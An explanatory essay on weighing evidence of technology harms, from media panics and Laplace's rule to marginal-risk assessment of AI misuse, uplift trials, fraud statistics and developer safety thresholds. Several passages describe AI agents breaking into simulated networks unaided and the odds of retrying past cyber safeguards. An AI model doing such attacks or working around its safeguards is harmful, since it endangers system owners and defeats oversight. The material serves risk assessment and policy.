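Orben's cycle would run in much the same way whether a medium was harmful or harmless. Worry about radio faded when television came along, even though no study had shown radio to be harmless. That an alarm faded is therefore poor evidence that it was false.

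Orben wants researchers to build theories that carry over from one medium to the next, for example about the activities a technology makes possible or the activities it displaces. She also asks them to be specific from the start, in five respects that she calls the UnITED framework:

- **Unique use:** study a feature that sets the technology apart, such as public comments on a teenager's photographs, instead of "screen time".
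- **Individual:** say which people the claim covers, and whether it compares different people or the same person at different times.
- **Time frame:** say whether the effect should appear after a minute or a year, and why.
- **Effect size:** say how large the effect is and why anyone should care about an effect of that size.
- **Direction:** allow for the possibility that unhappy teenagers use the technology more.

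Better studies still take time that governments may not have. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has adjusted to it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben therefore suggests that a panel of experts could recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes. Several governments are already acting early, though not necessarily with such a system. Britain, France and Spain are among the countries moving towards laws like Australia's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The researchers who studied the Australian law say its full effect may take years to emerge.

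Orben and Matias (2025) develop these proposals in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* and extend them to AI. According to the University of Cambridge, the proposals would let researchers test safety measures while still gathering evidence of harm, and would require less evidence when a company obstructs research. Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people could report harms. A registry would reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for, but like Wertham's files it would have no comparison group.

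### The argument from past false alarms

The argument that the next alarm is probably false has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier media caused alarm about harm to the young.
2. Those alarms were false.
3. The new technology is like the earlier media.
4. Therefore the alarm about the new technology is probably false.

Earlier media caused alarm. Socrates worried that writing would make young people forgetful, and eighteenth-century critics worried about addiction to novels.

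The claim that the alarms were false is much weaker. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on fear of technology among psychologists, asserts that history has repeatedly shown early concerns to be exaggerated and then inaccurate. That is too strong, because nobody found out whether the fears about comics were right, and theft probably did rise with television. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whom NetFamilyNews quotes, says instead that such panics are "almost always disproportionate to the real risk". This is easier to defend, because an alarm can be disproportionate when the harm is real but small. But it supports only the conclusion that the next harm will probably be smaller than critics fear.

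Whether a new technology resembles the old ones depends on the harm in question. Strangers can threaten a social media user, for example, which a comic book cannot do. Zachary Rausch, answering the comparison with past panics in Fortune, insists that this time "really is different". He may be right, but critics of earlier media also thought the latest one was different. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, thought radio worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Showing a difference takes evidence about the harm, and Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, complains that the case against social media relies on graphs covering only a few convenient years. Centerwall's case against television had a similar weakness. That weakness is a good reason to discount the graphs, but it doesn't show that the technology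 is safe.

AI also differs in who gives the warnings. The comics industry defended its product, but many of the loudest warnings of AI catastrophe come from the heads and scientists of the companies developing it, as *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) points out. The paper interprets these warnings as marketing, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful. A commercial motive is a reason to check a warning, but the warning may still be true. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* compares AI with past technologies more carefully. It notes that worries about the privacy effects of technologies from portable cameras to drones faded as people got used to them, and suggests that some worries about AI may do the same. It also argues that blackmail with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, raises no new ethical puzzle. That seems right, but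 deepfakes could still make blackmail more common.

### What four cases can prove

Suppose all the premises are true. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, turns a record of past cases into a probability for the next one. It assumes that some fixed share p of new media is harmful and that, before anyone looks at the record, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If s of n past cases were harmful, the probability that the next one is harmful is

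(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no harmful cases out of four, this is 1/6, or about 17%. To see why, note that if a share p of media is harmful, the probability of four harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)⁴. Weighting each value of p by that probability and taking the average gives

∫ p(1 − p)⁴ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)⁴ dp = (1/30) ÷ (1/5) = 1/6

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no past cases at all, the rule gives 1/2, so four false alarms would be real evidence. But four cases is still very few. Even after four harmless ones, there is a 5% probability that more than 45% of new media are harmful.

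The 1/6 figure holds only if the four cases are independent, similar and adequately tested, and it changes a good deal depending on how one counts them.

| How the cases are counted | Harmful cases | Probability for the next |
|---|---|---|
| All four were false alarms | 0 of 4 | 1/6 (17%) |
| Television did partial harm | 1 of 4 | 2/6 (33%) |
| Television did partial harm, and social media is undecided | 1 of 3 | 2/5 (40%) |
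| Television did partial harm, social media is undecided, and nobody tested comics | 1 of 2 | 2/4 (50%) |

If the last row is right, the probability is 50%, the same as the rule's starting value, so the past cases have not changed the odds. The rule also treats harm as yes or no. If television counts as harmful because theft rose, the 2/6 is the probability of some real harm, not of a doubling of homicide like the one Centerwall blamed on television.

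Weak tests also raise the figure. Suppose all four media looked harmless, but each study had only an even chance of detecting a real harm. The probability of four clean results is then (1 − p/2)⁴, and the same calculation gives about 31% instead of 17%. The cases are probably not independent, since most of the studies could detect quick effects much better than slow ones. If all four shared this weakness, they are closer to one test than to four, and one clean result lowers the figure only to 1/3.

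Adding older scares lowers the figure. Gray's *A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media* goes back to the "penny dreadfuls" of Victorian England, which reformers blamed for petty theft. Seven harmless cases would bring the figure to 1/9, but researchers tested most of these older media even less thoroughly than comics, so adding them mostly adds untested cases.

### What a record of false alarms can leave out

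A list of past panics may contain only false alarms, because people seldom keep calling an alarm a panic once it proves right. The sociologist David Garland observes that calling a reaction merely a moral panic has become "a familiar move" in public debate. Suppose four of ten alarms were right and historians call only the other six panics. Someone counting panics will then find no real harm in six cases, and Laplace's rule of succession will put the chance that the next alarm is right at 1/8, although the true share was 40%.

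Alarms about pollution and consumer products are a useful check, because officials often kept investigating them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or baseless scares. In about a third of them, including acid rain, the risk was real. A US government assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east, although critics had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests.

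Hansen and Tickner found only four real false alarms among the 88, but this number is misleadingly low because they counted a case only if a government had acted and scientists were highly confident there was no harm. That excluded the scare linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. It would presumably exclude comics too, since publishers wrote the Code and nobody has shown that comics were harmless. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that their method counted some highly uncertain risks as real. The study shows that a reputation as a false alarm can be wrong, but not how often alarms in general are right.

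Harm to a few people can also disappear in an average, as harm from sextortion would in the trials of social media. Orben writes in her doctoral thesis that the near-zero average associations she found do not rule out effects on a particular group. Orben and Matias give the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. At a London inquest, the coroner attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such technologies cause harm. The coroner's finding and a negligible average could both be correct. But a critic can suggest that any medium, including comics, harms a vulnerable minority, so the suggestion needs evidence about that group.

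A society may also stop noticing a harm once it has adapted to it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that people who grew up with a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. They may have learned from experience that the fear was wrong, or they may never have known anything else. First graders in the Canadian town with television slept a little less than those in the town without it, but a parent who had also grown up with television would have had no reason to think a child's bedtime was late. Once a medium is everywhere, researchers also have no group without it to use as a comparison.

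### The costs of mistaken alarm and mistaken calm

These objections show that the record of past scares is weak evidence of safety. But they don't justify acting on every alarm, because acting on a false one does harm too. The Comics Code limited what adults as well as children could read in comics for 57 years, and nobody showed that it prevented a crime.

Orben and Gray argue that media scares also draw attention from harder problems, such as poverty and poor schools. This is plausible, since blaming comics for delinquency was much easier than tackling its other causes. But showing that scares diverted attention requires knowing what politicians would have done otherwise. Senator Kefauver had already investigated organised crime, and without comics he might have turned to another industry rather than to poverty.

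Public health offers better evidence that false alarms can do harm. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans. Many of the experts he consulted thought there was little to lose. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The programme cost federal, state and local governments over $120 million, and lawsuits probably cost about $100 million more. Hansen and Tickner add that it took resources from work on other health risks, though they don't think the decision was clearly wrong given what officials knew.

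The experts' belief that there was little to lose resembles Haidt's argument in *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*. He compares restricting social media to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because a mistaken believer loses little. As in his later article with Rausch, he thinks a mistaken restriction would do little harm, and he says it could be reversed. But restrictions can last for decades, as the Code did, and a minimum age could cut some teenagers off from friends or support.

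Kaivanto (2025) argues that modest versions of the case for precaution and the case for innovation both require policymakers to weigh the losses from two mistakes, restricting a harmless technology and leaving a harmful one alone. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, A the loss from the first mistake, and M the loss from the second. Restriction is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)A, that is, if M is more than (1 − p)/p times A.

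- If p is 1/6, mistaken calm must cost more than five times as much as mistaken alarm.
- If p is 1/3, it must cost more than twice as much.
- If p is 1/2, it need only cost more.

Even someone who accepts the figure of 1/6 may therefore have reason to restrict a technology, if the possible harm is large and the restriction's downsides are small. M includes only the harm a restriction would prevent, minus the restriction's own downsides, so harm that would move to another channel doesn't count.

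Governments can also choose measures that limit the damage from either mistake. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Banning nitrites might have replaced one harm with another, because they also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite, along with an additive that blocks the compounds. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds. This step-by-step approach works when officials can see the results and correct mistakes in time, which they may be unable to do when harms are rare and very large.

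## Setting the baseline in an AI misuse assessment

Companies and governments have to judge the harm an AI system might do before anyone can count it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the quantity they need "marginal risk". It is the extra risk from deliberate misuse of a system, beyond the risk from technologies that people already have, such as web search or earlier models. As a formula,

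marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

where expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up. This is the definition of new harm with forecasts in place of counts, so displaced harm adds nothing to marginal risk. AI analysts call the counterfactual the baseline.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. A developer can't monitor or withdraw an open model after release, so critics feared that criminals would use such models freely. Their framework has six steps, and they worked through two examples, including software that finds security flaws automatically.

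1. Identify the threat. Hackers, small groups or governments could use a model to search other people's software for flaws.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Attackers already had automated search tools, and they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to fix them all.
3. List the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same search tools themselves and pay outsiders to report flaws.
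4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In February 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a developer watching its users can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from an owner doing the same.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
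6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools, would spend money on using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps for digitally altered sexual images, they concluded that it was considerable. They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left steps out. Those six may still be right, but they can't show on their own that open models added risk.

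The fourth and sixth steps of the framework are now dated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Step four's lack of evidence is therefore out of date, but the marginal risk remains unsettled because it depends on whether defenders fix such flaws before attackers find them. The framework is useful because it shows which part of the assessment to revise.

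Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risk and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### Models that start from harm without AI

The framework gives a verdict such as "low" or "considerable". Later researchers have tried to turn this into a number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack when attackers make little or no use of AI. They write it as a product of four factors:

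expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Assessors then estimate each factor again for attackers who have AI. An attack usually has several steps that must all work, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. If an attack has two steps, and one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 50%, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If AI help raises the harder step to 16%, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time.

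Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 100 attempts a year by a method that AI will later make easier, and 20 by another method. Both methods succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs the victim $1 million. When AI arrives, the criminals behind the 20 attempts switch to the easier method, newcomers make 10 more attempts, and the success rate across all 130 attempts is 8%.

| Invented case | Without AI | With AI | Change in losses |
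|---|---|---|---|
| Method that AI helps with | 100 attempts, $5.0 million | 130 attempts, $10.4 million | +$5.4 million |
| Other method | 20 attempts, $1.0 million | None | −$1.0 million |
| Total | $6.0 million | $10.4 million | +$4.4 million |

Someone who studied only the first method would report a rise of $5.4 million, but $1 million of that moved from the other method, so the new harm is $4.4 million. Of this, $3.6 million comes from the higher success rate of people who would have tried anyway (120 × 3% × $1 million), and $0.8 million comes from the newcomers. A journalist who added up every loss involving AI would get $10.4 million, more than twice the new harm.

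Anterola and colleagues use the same subtraction for each route an attacker might take, then add up the changes in harm. This excludes displaced harm from the total only if the analyst also estimates how much harm through the old routes falls.

The baseline is often the hardest part of a misuse assessment. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so an assessment based on those reports alone would start from a figure about one-thirtieth as large. Anterola and colleagues then consider a model that can carry out a whole network attack by itself. They calculate that, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if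 the model were open to the public. This implies that open public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. That figure is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, and most of the other inputs are their own guesses.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack. With the AI available in late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of them. It rose most, proportionally, for phishing by unskilled attackers. No single factor explained the increases, so AI seems to help with both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

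In the other two cases, espionage by top-level teams and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell below the baseline, but this may be an artefact of the estimation method. Nine human experts estimated the factors for only one kind of attack, and the researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the rest. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline data, which lowered the average. Where both groups made estimates, the humans expected a much larger rise in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

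The baseline data were poor too, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are still useful because they make disagreements specific. Two people who dispute whether AI makes cybercrime "significantly" worse may never settle it, but if one of them predicts a tenfold rise in yearly losses and losses the next year are about the same, that person has to explain the difference.

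### Uplift studies

An uplift study provides evidence about one of the four factors, the probability of success. Researchers give AI to some people but not others, then compare how well the two groups do a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five basic tasks, a safe stand-in for the work of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

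| Biology trial | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completion rate that experts and forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Most likely, the AI of mid-2025 helped novices modestly, and laboratory work was harder for them than experts had thought.

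The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so someone who succeeded in it might still fail outside it. It could also understate how much AI can help a determined person. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that 40% of participants with access to AI never showed it a photograph of their work.

Studies that need no laboratory are easier to run, but they don't test manual skill, so a novice who does well in one may still fail in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background worked on longer programming tasks.

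*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated cyberattacks. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical training.

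AI helped novices most at the start. The researchers think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, which matters for the other factors in the model. In the invented case, a trial that recruited only existing criminals would measure the rise from 5% to 8% but miss the ten attempts by newcomers. No trial that recruits its participants can measure how many people would try to commit a crime if it became easier.

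The cyber result was out of date before the trial's report came out at the end of May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents that were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, following simple instructions that took no knowledge of hacking to write, and the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the trial had eight hours.

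The biology researchers had the same difficulty, since developers released four leading models while the trial was running. The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. That works for a closed model, because its developer can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but not for an open one.

### What a capability test shows

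When an agent can do the whole task, testing it alone shows fairly well what a novice could do with it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of about 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

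These results are strong evidence that the newest models can break into a well-built network without human help. An analyst should raise the probability of success in any risk model that still uses 2025 figures. But the test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that the public versions have.

The other three factors depend on people, so a test of a model can't measure them. It can't show how many criminals would try or how often, and it can't show how much money customers would lose, because the network is simulated. The test also compares models with one another, while new harm depends on what each attacker could have done without any of them. A government's hackers might have broken in anyway, so they would mainly gain speed and lower costs, which could let them attack more targets. For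 someone with no skill, the chance of success might rise from almost nothing. The same test result therefore implies quite different amounts of new harm, depending on who gets the model.

Safeguards affect who gets a model's help with misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, ten would give a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice they are not independent, and OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so the true figure could be much lower. In the cyber trial, half the participants with AI met refusals, and two in five of those had to follow up three or more times.

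Defenders also have AI, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out any help it gives them. They want future tests to include people defending the network.

### No AI, web search or rival models

Most of the dispute about marginal risk comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose with a new model available, people cause $95 million of some harm each year.

| Baseline (invented) | Yearly harm at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
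|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | $40 million | $55 million |
| Web search without AI | $60 million | $35 million |
| Models that rivals already offer | $90 million | $5 million |

A baseline that assumes people have no other source of information is rarely the right one, since anyone without AI would still have the web. An analyst uses this baseline by accident when they ask a model for dangerous information, get a correct answer and count it as new risk without checking whether a web search would have found it.

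The biology trial, like most uplift studies, uses web search as its baseline. This baseline has become artificial because search engines now give AI answers. Hong and colleagues had to block those answers and every chatbot for the internet-only group, and four of its 76 members still admitted to occasionally using AI. The comparison measures what AI has added since it arrived, but not what a company adds by releasing one more model.

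A company that wants to know the effect of releasing its model has good reason to compare it with rivals' models. If criminals can already use a model that is nearly as good, they will mostly use that one if the company withholds its own.

The baseline moves with every release. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model adds 10% to the risk that existed before it. Risk goes from 100 to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. Each company truthfully reports a marginal risk of 10%, but together they have raised the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

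The no-AI and rival-model baselines differ in the same way as global and local effects in the social media debate. The rival-model baseline gives the effect of one company holding back while the others carry on. A government writing a rule for everyone needs the no-AI baseline, which gives the effect of the whole industry holding back. It would be unfair to blame the fifth company for the full 61%, because it could have prevented only its own share. But a regulator who looked only at the five separate reports would miss the total.

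A limit measured from a fixed date solves this problem but creates another. If risk could rise no more than 25% above its starting level, the first two companies could release their models but the third could not, even though its model adds the same percentage as theirs. A regulator could instead require stronger safeguards from every company once the total reached some level, including those that had already released. That works only for models that developers still control, so an open model would stay in everyone's baseline permanently.

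Open models also shorten the time during which a closed model adds much to what attackers can already do. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A company could cite this as a reason to release a model, since attackers will soon have an equivalent anyway. But those months may still help defenders who use them to repair their systems.

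### How companies and proposed rules treat rivals

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds at which leading developers promise extra precautions, as they stood in July 2026. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Under this threshold, rivals' releases therefore don't make a new model look safer. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds are based on what a model can do, without a counterfactual, so a model crosses them whatever else is on the market. AISI thinks its December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached "Critical". Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category in February 2026 and has no cyber threshold, though it still tests for cyber ability.

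A company's response after its model crosses a threshold can still depend on its rivals. OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour through the idea of marginal risk, so developers could use the first dangerous release to justify the next. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. Both statements are true, but companies can also use them as reasons to do less until others act.

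Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard to stop companies from matching whoever has the weakest rules. For cyberattacks, the lowest level would apply to any model that can complete a fixed simulated attack from start to finish, within a set computing budget, often enough to rule out a fluke. No model had done this before 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten runs, and in a later evaluation Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, did it in six of ten. The fifth company to reach this level would face the same requirement as the first, because the test stays the same whatever rivals release.

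The fixed test has its own weakness because it responds to ability rather than harm. A model could cross it when most attackers had equally good tools, so the extra precautions would prevent very little. The proposal also has no enforcer. California's law on advanced AI penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, but not for setting a weaker one than its competitors. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to propose a number.

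### When there is no past total

An analyst can at least try to measure fraud losses before and after a technology arrives, but there is no series of past cases for a biological attack that kills a million people. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years still sets an upper limit on how likely they are. The limit is loose. If the yearly probability of such an attack is p, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 6%. An analyst therefore can't tell from 50 years without an attack whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

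Watching what happens next doesn't help much either. Suppose AI doubled the yearly probability of such an attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of ten years without one would fall only from 90% to 82%, so that outcome would be likely either way. Expected deaths would still rise by 10,000 a year (1% of a million). These figures are invented, but the difficulty applies to any rare and very large harm.

Without direct observation, an analyst can break the attack into steps and estimate each, run trials on safe versions of some steps, or ask experts and forecasters about the rest. All three methods depend heavily on judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* shows how trials and forecasts can be combined. Its forecasters thought that if a repeat of the biology trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood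 of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

That answer would make sense if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk. If their part rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would go from 1 to 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. But there is no outbreak record to check the quarter against, and the forecasters may have reasoned differently. Forecasts about the trial were well off, as the 27% and 12% in the table show. The Institute found that forecasters agreed more closely after seeing the trial's results and each other's answers. This agreement is reassuring only if the trial was a good guide, because people can also converge on a mistake.

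Developers increasingly assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. A 10% chance that the argument fails is large when the potential harm is a million deaths, although a failed argument doesn't mean the harm will occur.

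### Who has to prove what

Inconclusive evidence is normal in these assessments, so the conclusion often depends on who has the burden of proof. In the biology trial, critics who had to prove that AI helps novices would fail, because the main result showed no effect. A developer who had to rule out a doubling of novices' success would fail on the same data, because the plausible range on a typical task went up to 2.62 times the success rate without AI.

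Kapoor and colleagues mostly place the burden of proof on those who claim a risk. They say that past studies failed to show marginal risk, and call for better ones. For common harms this is reasonable, because researchers can gather the evidence and a government can act on it later. It also guards against treating any plausible harm as a real one, as people did in earlier media scares. Requiring developers to prove a model harmless would have drawbacks too, because they could never release anything, and defenders would lose the same tools as attackers.

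If a catastrophe is rare, proof of the risk might not come until it happens. Other industries don't wait for such proof. American regulators require failures that would bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can't wait for crashes to establish that rate. AI developers also hold most of the relevant evidence, including versions of their models without safeguards and records of how people use them.

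A sensible rule would require anyone who alleges a catastrophic risk to describe step by step how it could happen and show which step the model makes easier. Otherwise, any invented disaster could block any product. The developer would then have to show that the added risk stays below a limit set by a public authority, measured from a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release their models. The standard should be strictest for open models, because nobody can recall them if the risk estimate proves wrong.

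The METR author argues that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will have nothing ready when it does. He wants companies to develop safeguards early and decide beforehand which results would make them necessary. Companies can do this before anyone settles the burden of proof, and they give up much less than they would by withholding a model. They do have to keep to their decision when the result arrives, even if a rival has already released something similar.

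## What the evidence shows for AI fraud, sexual imagery and influence campaigns

Fraud, faked sexual images and covert propaganda are already common enough to count, so analysts don't have to rely on forecasts. But the counts journalists quote most often cover only "AI-enabled" cases. They leave out the same harms done by older means, so they can't show whether the AI cases are new or displaced harm.

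### Fraud before and after AI

The main AI-assisted frauds all have older versions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that romance scams long predate AI. Callers pretended to be grandchildren in trouble before software could copy a voice. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the investment scams that cost Americans the most come largely from criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to run them, though a chatbot can now do much of the writing.

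A label such as "deepfake fraud" describes the fraudster's method. If every email fraudster began using a chatbot to write emails in the same year that the number of victims fell by half, AI-enabled fraud would rise from zero to 100% of email fraud. Counts of AI-enabled fraud would measure new harm only if none of the fraudsters would have committed the fraud without AI.

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The FBI did not use this label in the two previous years, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI is involved. As more of them learn to recognise it, the AI-related count will probably rise whether or not fraud does.

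The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from the mix of crimes, so it is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging. Investment scams, which have some of the largest losses, make up 19% of AI-related complaints and 7% of all complaints. AI-related losses are larger for some types of fraud but not for others.

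| Type of fraud (FBI, 2025) | Share of losses marked AI-related | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech support | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and similar | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Only 135 complaints about this fraud mentioned AI, so a few large thefts could account for the high average. Victims who lost a lot may also be more likely to learn how the fraud worked.

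Total losses reported to the FBI cover every method of fraud, so they are a better place to look for new harm. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, then to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Whether fraud sped up after 2022 depends on how one extends the earlier trend. If losses had kept growing by about $3 billion a year, they would have reached roughly $19.4 billion in 2025, which leaves about $1.5 billion to explain. If they had kept growing by 49% a year, as they did in 2022, they would have reached about $34 billion, and AI would appear to have prevented fraud. The conclusion in the invented television example also changed when the analyst switched from numbers to percentages. The FBI totals also exclude losses that victims never reported.

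### What victims report in England and Wales

The household crime survey for England and Wales includes unreported fraud. ONS estimates there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier and 34% more than in the year to March 2017. The estimate had fallen to 3.2 million in the year to March 2024, below the 2017 figure, before rising to 4.2 million a year later.

The sudden rise in fraud soon after AI tools became common could mean that AI is adding fraud, but it also fits other explanations. The survey has no question about AI, and many victims wouldn't know whether it was used. Comparing types of fraud provides a partial check. About 0.3 million of the latest rise of 0.4 million came from bank and credit account fraud, in which thieves usually obtain or use someone's account or card details. Frauds that depend more on persuading the victim, such as fake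 investments, changed much less in total. This is some evidence against AI conversation driving the increase, although AI may also help thieves trick people into giving up their details.

Over the same nine years, computer misuse (hacking and viruses) fell from about 1.8 million incidents to 817,000. Fraud and computer misuse together totaled about 5.2 million incidents in 2017 and 5.3 million in 2026. Fraud alone rose substantially, but the combined total hardly changed.

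The number of frauds is also a poor measure of how much people lost. In the year to March 2025, according to the ONS, about 3 million frauds involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of them. A refunded card payment and a pension lost to a fake investment each count as one fraud. If AI mostly makes the rare, expensive frauds more successful, total losses could rise a lot while the number of frauds barely changes.

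Fraud reports from the industry rose much faster than the survey estimate. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, referred about a million reports to the national fraud reporting service in the year to June 2026, up 79% on the year before. ONS attributes the rise mainly to closer engagement with UK Finance's members. Because banks were mostly passing on more of what they already knew, the increase is weak evidence of growth in AI fraud such as voice cloning.

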